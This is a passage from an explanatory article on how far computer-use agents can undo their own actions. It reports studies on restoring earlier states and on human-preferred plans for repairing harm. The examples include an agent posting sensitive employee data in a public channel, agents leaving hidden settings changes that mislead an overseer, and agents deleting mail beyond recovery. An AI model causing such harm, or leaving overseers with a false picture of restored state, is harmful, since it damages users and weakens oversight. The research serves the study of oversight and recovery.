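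None of the messages was a plain "stop", and a language model had written them to be clear and complete. A person in a hurry might type "no, the other one", which would be harder to act on. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but they would still have to find and change everything that depended on the old instruction.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Undo is easy to provide when the software has saved an earlier version. Otherwise, the agent has to reverse its changes through the same menus and files it used to make them. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer can do this.

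The researchers recorded successful runs, replayed each one several times, and kept only those that worked every time. Then they chose a point partway through a run, let the agent go wrong from there, and gave it a chance to return to that point. To check whether it had, they replayed the rest of the original run. If the task still came out right and the screen matched, the agent had restored the earlier state.

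Checking only the screen would have been unreliable, because an agent may have changed a hidden settings file while the window looks exactly as it did before. An overseer who presses undo and sees her familiar inbox could wrongly assume that everything is back to normal.

Agents left to continue from the error rarely returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest of the openly available models tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Agents can sometimes correct an error without going back, so this rate doesn't exactly measure how often they fix mistakes. Explicitly directing agents to restore the earlier state raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The improvement was largest for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but even the best was not fully reliable.

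So an agent may be able to reverse its work but not do so unless someone asks. A non-expert can ask, but she may find it harder to say which earlier state she wants. The experiment specified that state for the agent by showing it a picture of the target.

A failed attempt to go back can also make things worse. In one example, a terminal window covered the menu that the agent was supposed to restore, but the agent carried on as if the menu were still open. Adding a recovery step to full tasks raised Sonnet's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered EvoCUA's from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so there is no reason here to expect that agents can yet save many tasks from failing by undoing their own actions.

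More mechanical ways to go back each have limits. Software can reset the environment and repeat every action before the mistake. This works in a laboratory, but nobody can reset a live website or another person's computer. If an inbox agent went wrong at its thirty-ninth action, repeating the first 38 at 3 seconds each would take nearly two minutes, and any emails among them would go out twice. The browser's back button is quicker, but it works only on the web and may not reverse an action's important effects, as with the sofa order.

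Some harm can't be undone by restoring an earlier state, so it can only be limited. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgements about which of two recovery plans people preferred after an agent had caused damage. People generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough. When users were vulnerable, as in mental health support, people gave more weight to explaining what had happened and leaving choices to the user.

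They also disagreed with one another a lot. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two plans in a pair were equally popular overall, two people would have chosen the same one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a real difference in values rather than careless rating, although their figures can't rule out some carelessness. Either way, an agent that chose a remedy without asking would often choose one its user didn't want.

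The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of ten plans written by an agent. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to deal with harm already done. People preferred the resulting repairs to those of the same agent without the model about 67% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how often either repair fully worked. In the tests, the agent was also told that something had gone wrong, whereas in ordinary use somebody has to notice the problem first.

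In one task, an agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public channel of a workplace chat program. It deleted the post, checked who could still open the file, shared it in the correct private channel and told the people concerned. That is a good response, but anyone who had already read the file would still know its contents.

Sent messages are hard to undo because the sender no longer controls every copy and the recipient may already have acted on them. If the woman's agent tells her landlord that she is moving out, she can send a correction, but she can't withdraw the advertisement he has since placed for a new tenant. Email programs that offer to "undo" a sent message usually just wait a few seconds before sending it.

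A command to restore deleted data can work only if a copy exists somewhere. The landlord's message is recoverable as long as deleted mail goes to a bin. If the agent has also emptied the bin to free up space, no wording of "undo" will bring the message back unless the email provider keeps a backup. A designer who wants reverse to work therefore has to prepare before the agent acts, by keeping copies of data and delaying outgoing messages. If neither is possible for an action, the user should get the chance to refuse it first.
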